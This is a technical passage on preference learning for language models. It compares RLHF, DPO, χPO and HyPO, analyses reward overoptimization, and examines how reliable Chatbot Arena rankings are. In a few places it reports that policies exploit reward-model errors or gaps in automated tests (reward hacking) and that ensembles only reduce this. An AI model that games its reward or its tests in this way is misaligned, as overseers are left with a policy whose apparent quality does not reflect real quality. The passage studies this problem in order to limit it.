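A policy can have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy and still produce some responses far more often than the reference policy does. If it gives 10% of its output to a response that the reference policy produces once in 220,000 times, the divergence can be as low as about 0.9. This is because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 10 here, while the ratio itself is 22,000. Song and colleagues conjecture that for this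 reason RLHF with the usual penalty on the divergence cannot achieve a useful guarantee when the data cover only the best policy. An earlier method achieved one by adding explicit pessimism, but they consider it too hard to compute for language models.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the usual KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that it also penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, minus 1. This divergence is about 2,200 in the example with the 1-in-220,000 response. They prove a guarantee for χPO that requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match.

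To see why the stronger penalty helps, suppose one adds half the chi-squared divergence to the usual distance. The ideal policy then satisfies

score = β × (ratio + log ratio) + constant,

whereas the usual penalty gives β × log ratio + constant. When a score is high, the ratio now grows roughly in proportion to score/β instead of exponentially. The next table returns to the response with a reference probability of 0.001 and a score 5 too high.

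| β | Share with the usual penalty | Share with the chi-squared term added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 5% |

This has the same effect as pessimism, without estimating how uncertain each score is. It treats responses that the reference policy rarely produces as uncertain, which is reasonable if the compared responses came from that policy. Like pessimism, it can also suppress a good response because it is rare. If the rare response really were 5 points better than the others, the policy would still produce it only 0.4% of the time at β = 1.

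Developers can also penalise uncertainty directly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) does this within DPO, either by subtracting a penalty from the score or by applying an "energy factor". Such a method works well only if its uncertainty estimates are accurate.

### When a separate reward model learns faster

RLHF and DPO differ in more than coverage. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first assume unlimited data and ask what happens when a model cannot represent the right answer.

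| What the models can represent | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Both the true scores and the best policy | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| The true scores only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| The best policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither, with equivalent limits on both models | RLHF and DPO perform equally well |

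When the reward model can represent the true scores but the policy model can't represent the best policy, RLHF fits the scores exactly and then finds the best policy that the policy model can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implied scores best predict the comparisons, which may not be the policy with the best true score. Judging fresh responses during DPO training does not always fix this. When the policy model can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true scores, RLHF optimises the wrong scores and DPO avoids the error. If neither model is adequate and their limits differ, either method can produce the better policy.

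For limited data, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which DPO needs more comparisons than reward learning does, even though both the policy and the reward model could represent the right answer. A response consists of two tokens, and the first token's contribution to the score depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can learn this from few comparisons by favouring solutions with few non-zero weights. The policy is harder to learn because it chooses the first token before the second, so the right probability for the first token depends on how well the response is likely to continue, which can involve all d features.

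When only k of d features are relevant, the error of DPO's implied scores after n comparisons is provably at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model can achieve an error of order √(k log d / n). Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000 and k = 10, these errors are 0.5 and 0.19 after 2,000 comparisons. The reward model's advantage in these bounds disappears after about d²/(k log d) comparisons, or 14,500 in this case. A more exhaustive search for the k relevant features would reduce the reward model's error to order k log d / n, which is smaller than d/n for every n, but that search requires much more computation.

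The prediction was tested on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. As the number of pairs fell, reward models did better than DPO's implied scores at judging both which response was better and which was safer. This supports the argument in cases where the dataset is small. However, the models were also small, and the theorem covers one constructed task whose true scores are unusually simple.

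### Experiments on drift and overoptimization

Song and colleagues tested whether DPO's problems come partly from not penalising unseen responses. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), uses the same preference pairs as DPO. It also samples new responses from the policy during training and uses them to penalise the policy's distance from the reference policy. Nobody judges the new responses, so they add no information about quality.

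They trained both methods on summaries of online posts, with three runs for each model size, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Model size and method | Win rate | Distance from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

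The difference in win rate for the smaller model is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, so it is only weak evidence. The differences in distance from the reference policy are much clearer. After five passes through the data instead of one, the larger model also stayed closer to the reference policy when trained with HyPO than with DPO.

For general chat, DPO and HyPO were each used to train the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat responses, from 26.0% to 28.4%, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 30.7% and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 8.09.

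These results suggest that uncontrolled drift accounts for part of the harm, since HyPO reduced it without any new judgements. But HyPO's win rates on the summaries were still below published results for RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, a possibility their theory doesn't cover.

Another way to limit overoptimization is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose one of five models overrates the response from the first example by 5 and the other four score it correctly. Averaging the scores reduces the error to 1, and at β = 0.5 the policy produces the response 0.7% of the time instead of 96%. Using the lowest score keeps the share at 0.1%. Neither method helps if all five models make the same error.

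Reward models trained on the same thin data are likely to share errors. In the earlier example, the compared responses never differed in accuracy, so five linear reward models that started with zero weight on accuracy would all wrongly keep it at zero. Different starting weights would reveal the uncertainty in that simple case, but large networks that start from the same language model may share many of its tendencies. In a 2023 study, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

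### Sparse data, wrong models and biased judges

The total error in a score affects the policy in the same way whatever caused it. Suppose the overrating of 5 consists of 2 points of random error from sparse data, 2 points because the reward model can't represent the true score, and 1 point because judges prefer a superficial feature. At β = 0.5, the policy produces the response 96% of the time. Removing only the random error would reduce this to 29%, removing only the judges' bias would reduce it to 75%, and removing both the random error and the reward model's error would reduce it to 0.7%. The effect of removing one error depends on which others remain, so no cause accounts for a fixed percentage of the harm.

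In their neural-network experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a larger reward model to generate labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so biased judges and circular preferences could not have caused the overoptimization. Limited data or the limits of the smaller reward models must have been enough to cause it. Label smoothing helped, which suggests that noise in the labels was involved. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimization mainly to random variation in the preference data but accept that bias may contribute.

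Shi and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, a wrong model can also prevent training from identifying the best option. Biased judges can have the same effect. If they systematically overrate a style by 2 points, a perfect reward model with unlimited comparisons will learn those 2 points, and at β = 1 the policy will produce the style e² ≈ 7.4 times as often, relative to equally good responses.

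None of this shows how much each cause contributes in a current language model. An experiment could help measure this by separately varying the number of comparisons, the size of the reward model and the judges, then comparing the resulting policies at the same distance from the reference policy. Random error would be an important cause if more comparisons of the same kind reduced the fall in true quality, while bias would be an important cause if only different judges reduced it.

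### Fresh comparisons, AI judges and checkable answers

Developers can address much of this problem by training the policy a little, collecting comparisons of the responses it now produces, updating the scores and repeating. The policy produces an overrated response more often after training, so judges are more likely to compare it with others.

In the first example, the response had a reference probability of 0.001, so about two of 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would compare it with a different response. After training at β = 1, the response makes up 13% of the output, and about 225 of 1,000 new pairs would compare it with a different one. Since all the responses are equally good, those 225 comparisons would measure its advantage over the others with a standard error of about 0.13. An error of 5 would be obvious, and the next update would remove it.

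Shi and colleagues prove that DPO with fresh comparisons can do better than both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model and the policy have equivalent limits and neither can represent the right answer. They also analyse a way of choosing pairs that combines samples from the current policy with samples from versions shifted towards and away from the reference policy. With these pairs, each training step approximately follows the true objective, provided the implied scores are already close to the true ones. The approximation can be poor if the scores have a wide range or fit badly. In their experiments, reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model had a larger advantage over DPO with fresh comparisons when the range was wider. Song and colleagues cite empirical work that also finds that training on the policy's own responses does better than training on a fixed dataset.

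Fresh samples are less effective at correcting scores that are too low. Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent response 10% of the time, but the reward model wrongly scores it 3 below the others. After training with β = 0.5, the policy would produce it only 0.03% of the time. About one in 2,000 new pairs would include it, so judges would rarely be able to correct the error. Continuing to compare some samples from the reference policy would help.

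Collecting new comparisons can also change which policy scores best on the training objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the way developers sample opponents as an explicit part of IPO's objective and analyses DPO in a similar way. In the earlier political example, A beat B and C 60% of the time, while B beat C 95% of the time. If opponents are equally often A, B and C, and a response wins half the time against itself, B wins 62% of the time on average and A wins 57%. If the policy then stops producing the badly written C, and opponents are equally often A and B, A wins 55% of the time and B wins 45%. IPO would therefore favour B at first and A later, even though nobody's preferences changed.

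AI judges make it affordable to collect this many comparisons, such as the millions of pairs used to train the Skywork reward models. Having several judges vote on each pair reduces random error, but if they all favour confident or polished answers, more votes will make the same wrong label more certain. A developer can check for this shared bias by having people judge a sample of the responses that the trained policy produces most often.

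For some tasks, developers don't need preference data. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code against tests. It can check every response the policy produces, including kinds that no judge has seen, so thin coverage of preferences is no longer a problem. The policy can still exploit gaps in the tests, which more preference data would not fix. These checks also can't establish which of two correct explanations of the tides a reader would find clearer. To train for qualities like clarity, developers still need comparisons, and the policy can still move towards responses that the comparisons cover poorly.

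## Choosing comparisons and checking a declared winner

An analyst who can choose which pairs judges see can often find the best option with far fewer comparisons by focusing on options that might still win. However the pairs were chosen, the analyst should check the declared winner before anyone relies on it. Public rankings of language models provide well-documented examples of what analysts can learn from such checks.

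### Dropping clear losers early

Suppose three of 16 options score 0.2 below the best and twelve score 1 below it. If judges compare all 120 pairs equally often, the best option has a 95% chance of finishing first after about 66 comparisons per pair, or about 7,900 in total. Most of those comparisons involve options that have almost no chance of winning.

The analyst could instead work in two rounds. In the first, judges compare every pair ten times, which takes 1,200 comparisons and gives score differences a standard error of about 0.24. The analyst then drops every option whose estimate is more than 0.6 below the leader's. Each of the twelve weak options survives less than 5% of the time. The best option is dropped only if a contender is estimated to be more than 0.6 ahead when it is really 0.2 behind, which happens about once in a thousand tries.

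That usually leaves four options or fewer. If all four contenders remain, judges compare each of their six pairs 229 times, which adds 1,374 comparisons. The second round's results alone identify the best option with about 95% probability. The total is about 2,600 comparisons, a third as many as in the uniform design. A weak option that survives by luck adds about 500 comparisons.

The saving depends on how widely the scores are spread. If all 15 rivals were 0.2 behind, the first round would remove very few of them. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and When Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, an adaptive method needs a number of comparisons proportional to

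Σ 1/gapᵢ²,

where gapᵢ is option i's distance behind the best or, for the best option, its lead over the runner-up. They measure these gaps in average win rates. With score gaps as a rough substitute, the sum in the example is 4 × 25 + 12 × 1 = 112. A uniform design has to treat every option as if it were a close contender, which gives 16 × 25 = 400.

Choosing each pair in the light of earlier results is known as the dueling bandit problem, which Yue, Joachims and colleagues introduced in 2009. Some methods for it minimise the total shortfall of the options shown during the search, which suits a website that has to serve users while it learns. Others try to find a good option with as few comparisons as possible. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, give a method of this second kind. With probability 1 − δ, it finds an option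 that loses to the best at most a share ½ + ε of the time, after a number of comparisons of order

n (1 + log(1/δ)) / ε².

A knockout tournament avoids the factor of log n that appears in the law for uniform sampling. Each round eliminates half the options, so later rounds can use more comparisons per match while the total stays proportional to n. The guarantee covers preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and some others.

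Adaptive collection can also introduce new errors. If two options are equally good and the analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a winner is about 19%. Valid methods use wider intervals to account for repeated testing, or collect fresh data for the final decision, as in the example. Elimination can also change the winner when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier political example, B leads while all three responses remain, but after C is eliminated, A beats B 60 to 40.

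The right rule also depends on whether the analyst wants the winner or the whole ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Chatbot Arena, quote a rule that the site's organisers proposed in 2024. It selects each pair of models with probability proportional to

√(σ²/m) − √(σ²/(m + 1)),

where m is the number of comparisons of the pair so far and σ² is the estimated variance for its win rate. This is how much one more vote would shrink the standard error. If two pairs have the same variance, the rule favours one with 10 votes over one with 1,000 by about 930 to 1. It improves the whole table, including contests between weak models that have no bearing on first place. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the site was using it.

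### Choosing pairs for a reward model

In a reward model with shared features, a comparison is most useful when its two responses differ in features whose weights are still uncertain. If z is the feature difference and p is the predicted chance that one response wins, the comparison adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to an information matrix H, whose inverse gives the variances of the estimated weights. Statisticians use optimal design to choose pairs that make H large by a given criterion. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, while a G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty among the predictions that matter to the analyst.

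Suppose judges have made 90 comparisons in which only length differed and 10 in which only accuracy differed, all between evenly matched responses. The weight for length has a standard error of 0.21 and the weight for accuracy 0.63. Another length comparison would multiply the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + 1/90, and another accuracy comparison would multiply it by 1 + 1/10. D-optimal selection therefore keeps choosing accuracy until both have 90 comparisons.

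Random selection can miss a feature. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a policy with a constant loss, while the loss under their active method shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons. For example, suppose that only 100 prompts in a pool of a million have responses that differ in accuracy. A random sample of 1,000 prompts misses all 100 about 90% of the time, and the weight for accuracy then stays unknown. An active method can find those 100 before any judge answers, because it only has to look for pairs with a large zᵀH⁻¹z. If users' prompts resemble the pool, the error affects only one prompt in 10,000. It becomes serious if such prompts are common in use, or if the developer cares about the worst case.

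Experiments on human preference data have found that choosing comparisons actively can substantially reduce the number of labels needed, but not with every method. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports needing 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets. It attributes the disappointing results of earlier attempts to use this kind of active learning for preferences to redundancy. Choosing the pairs about which the model is most uncertain tends to select many similar pairs, even though labelling one would remove much of the uncertainty about the others. The paper's method therefore also favours variety among the prompts.

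Choosing pairs with a predicted result near 50:50 can waste labels. Two near-copies of one response have such a prediction, but their features barely differ, so comparing them adds almost nothing to H. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, even well-spread pairs helped little when the true margins were small. *Reviving the Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies optimal design to the last layer of a reward model and recommends pairs with moderate score differences that together cover the feature space. Comparing responses to different prompts made the method more efficient, but it is doubtful that people can judge such pairs reliably.

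### Another judgement or another pair

With a fixed budget, developers must choose whether to ask several judges about one pair or one judge about several pairs. When the reward model's assumptions hold, three judgements of one pair add no more information than single judgements of three similar pairs, and three different pairs can cover more features. Repetition does make each pair's label more accurate. If judges prefer the more popular response 75% of the time, a single judgement gives the wrong label for 25% of pairs, and the majority of three for 16%.

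Merging repeated votes into one majority label also loses information. For evenly matched responses, the majority of three votes carries as much information about the score gap as 2.25 separate judgements. If the developer trains on the majority labels as if they were single judgements, the fitted scores are too far apart. A true preference of 75:25 becomes 84:16, which raises the fitted gap from 1.10 to 1.69. In reinforcement learning, this has the same effect as cutting the penalty strength β by about a third. Training on all three votes avoids both problems.

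Repeating a comparison makes more sense when responses are expensive to produce or when developers need to determine which of two particular options is better. Developers also need some repeated judgements to measure how much judges disagree, since a single vote per pair can't show that.

### Counts and connections

The quickest check on a declared winner is to count each option's comparisons, because k comparisons leave a standard error of at least 2/√k in the option's score, measured in log-odds. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reports scores on a scale where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is at least about 11 points, and a 95% interval extends at least about 22 points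 either way.

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the language-model developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena's ranking site without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores' intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, as the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but it also means that a difference of a few places in the ranking may be due to chance alone.

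The analyst next checks that the comparison graph is connected and that Ford's condition holds. Retiring models from a ranking might threaten both. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with seven models and 2,000 votes, they restricted which models could be compared, and the resulting ranking misplaced four of the seven. They did not show that the real graph had split. A retired model gains no new links, but its old votes still connect it to the models it was compared with, as long as the analyst keeps those votes in the fit.

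A more immediate problem is that the questions change. The audit found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In another simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and only 20% on another. If both kinds were equally common, B would win 55% of the time and lead by 0.2 in log-odds. If D retires while judges are still using only the first kind, B's estimated lead is 2.2. When Singh and colleagues retired D halfway through, as the tasks were changing, the ranking of the other models changed too. Refitting the ranking model to recent votes alone is a simple check for this problem, though it gives wider intervals.

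### The weakest link and uneven sampling

A connected comparison graph can still link the leader and a rival only weakly. The effective resistance between two options gives the resulting error in their estimated difference. The analyst can also remove one option at a time and refit. If removing a baseline model makes the leader's margin over a rival much less certain, most of the evidence for that margin comes from comparisons with that model, and the obvious remedy is to compare the leader and the rival directly.

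Uneven sampling makes estimates less precise for the options that appear least. Singh and colleagues estimated that, between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with 3.3% for the developer Reka. At those rates, the standard error for Reka's model would be about three times as large as theirs after the same number of days. Arena responded that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

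Showing the leaders more often is a sensible way to find the winner, and it resembles the second round of the elimination above. It also gives the leaders' developers more votes and prompts, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of the data, while 83 models with openly released weights had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena criticised an early figure that counted only the fully open-source models. It put the share for all open models at 40.9%, close to the audit's combined 38.6%.

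The site's written policy has since changed. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* said that public models typically had an equal chance of being selected, though the chance might be raised for new or leading models. The current version keeps the equal-chance rule and still allows adjustments, but no longer gives new or leading models as an example. Both versions say that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever selection probabilities the site uses. Reweighting can correct for the mix of opponents, but the scores of rarely shown models will still be less precise.

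### Intervals for the lead

The analyst should calculate an interval for the difference between two scores, because separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. With 1,000 votes each, two models' 95% intervals overlap until their scores are about 43 points apart. But the difference has a standard error of about 15.5 points, so a 35-point lead is clear if the pair was chosen in advance.

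The usual normal interval requires a well-balanced graph. Han and colleagues prove that it is valid for large n if

(spectral gap)² × effective resistance

grows faster than (log n)⁴. When judges compare all pairs equally often, the expression is about twice the number of votes per option. With 50 models and 1,000 votes each, that is about 2,000, compared with 234 for (log 50)⁴. In the earlier two-hub design with 1,000 ordinary options, the expression is only 0.07 for the hubs, against about 2,300. The theorem gives no constants, so these figures only indicate scale.

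The theorem also applies to a pair that the analyst chose before seeing the results. An analyst who tests the leader against the runner-up has chosen both because of their results, so an ordinary 95% interval for their difference can be misleading.

A confidence set for first place deals with this. The analyst keeps every option unless some rival is ahead of it by more than z standard errors, with z large enough for the error rate of each contest to be 5% divided by the number of rivals. The true best option can drop out only if one of its own contests goes badly wrong, so by the union bound it stays in the set with at least 95% probability. For 50 models, z is about 3.08. If the models are similar in quality and well mixed, the set contains every model within the following distance of the leader:

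| Votes per model | Distance from the leader | Equivalent preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 points | 57:43 |
| 5,000 | 21 points | 53:47 |
| 20,000 | 11 points | 51.5:48.5 |
| 100,000 | 5 points | 50.7:49.3 |

Arena has published ranks based on a similar idea, which Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. With equal vote counts, two intervals stop overlapping when the difference between the scores is about 2.77 times its standard error. That threshold is slightly too lenient for 50 models but much better than ranking by the scores alone.

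All these intervals measure random error, but voters can also be biased. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an example from May 2026, when the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry fit, similar to the home-advantage term that Fang and colleagues describe in sport. Without these terms, more votes would have narrowed the intervals around biased scores.

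### Dropping a few votes

Huang and colleagues ask how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimate each vote's influence on the leader's margin. They then remove the most influential votes and fit the model again, which confirms any change they report. However, the search can miss a smaller set that would change the leader, so a ranking that passes this check may still be fragile.

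A vote has most influence when it was a surprise and when it carries a lot of the evidence about the two leading options. In the language of circuits, its effect on the margin is roughly

(result − predicted probability) × voltage difference between the two options compared,

when one unit of current enters at the leader and leaves at the runner-up, and each wire has conductance p(1 − p).

The following table gives the number of votes or games whose removal changed first place. The last column uses ranks based on intervals, so a change there means that a model joined or left the group in first place.

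| Data | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |
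| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 (0.02%) | – |

In the first row, the two leading models were versions of GPT-4. One of them lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, in the two removed votes. An AI judge rated both votes as unusual.

The result mainly shows that the two models were almost tied. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one very surprising loss raises its score by about 0.2 points. Removing two can therefore reverse only a lead of about a third of a point, or a preference of 50.05 to 49.95, while the standard error would be about 7 points. A confidence interval for the difference would already have shown that the lead was too small to name a winner. Removing votes at random is also much less likely to change the leader than removing those with the most influence on the ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, the leader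 stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. It never changed in the other datasets.

The percentage of votes that must be removed to cancel a lead is hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. Suppose judges compare two options m times and the leader is z standard errors ahead. The leader has about z√m more wins than losses, so removing that many of its wins, or z/√m of the data, cancels the lead. For a lead of two standard errors, this is 2% of 10,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million. In a large dataset, removing 1% of the votes, all wins for the leader, can therefore change the result even when the difference is statistically clear.

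Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain the robustness of MT-bench, a set of 80 questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models and has far fewer votes, and they find that the margin between the leading models matters too. The data don't separate the effects of these factors.

The test is most useful for finding votes to inspect. If a few influential votes come from one user or one prompt, or are obvious mistakes, the analyst has a reason to distrust them. If they look ordinary, removing them just because they change the result would introduce a new bias.

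### Results that readers never see

None of these checks works properly if someone hides some options. Singh and colleagues found that developers could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only one. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They did this mostly by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so the attribution could contain mistakes.

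If a developer publishes the version with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. If 50 identical versions each receive 3,000 votes, the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average. With 27 versions and 1,000 votes each, it will be about 22 points too high. Arena's own analysis gives about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced gains of 50 points or more, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulation also let the versions differ in true quality, so part of the gain reflected a better model.

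Fresh votes for the published version remove the error that luck added to its score but leave any real improvement. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is a proper use of the site. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an early reply from Arena did not address developers being free to test dozens of versions without publishing the lower scores.

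Arena promised to label retired models more clearly and to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Under its current policy, it publishes a list of retired models and marks a score as preliminary if voting took place before the model's release. The label stays until "enough fresh votes" arrive, but Arena doesn't specify a number. Developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Fresh votes should correct the published score, but readers can't tell how many versions the developer tried.

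### One winner or a set

After the twelve judgements about the tides, response C leads A by 0.13 (standard error about 0.88) and B by 0.75 (standard error about 0.77), so the confidence set contains all three. Reporting C as the best would claim more than the data support. But a user waiting for an explanation needs one response, and C is a reasonable choice.

An analyst can sometimes name a single option and still guarantee that it is close to the best. The distance in the table of confidence sets also limits how far the leader can be behind the true best option. With 5,000 votes per model, there is at least a 95% probability that the leader is no more than 21 points worse than any other model. Within that limit, people would prefer the true best model to the leader at most 53 times in 100. That may be enough certainty for someone choosing a chatbot, who can then reasonably choose among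 the models in the set by price or speed.

A company that advertises its model as the best is making a stronger claim, which requires a set with only one member. A report of the whole set should say that the data can't separate its members, which doesn't mean they are equally good. If it matters which is best, judges can compare only those options again.
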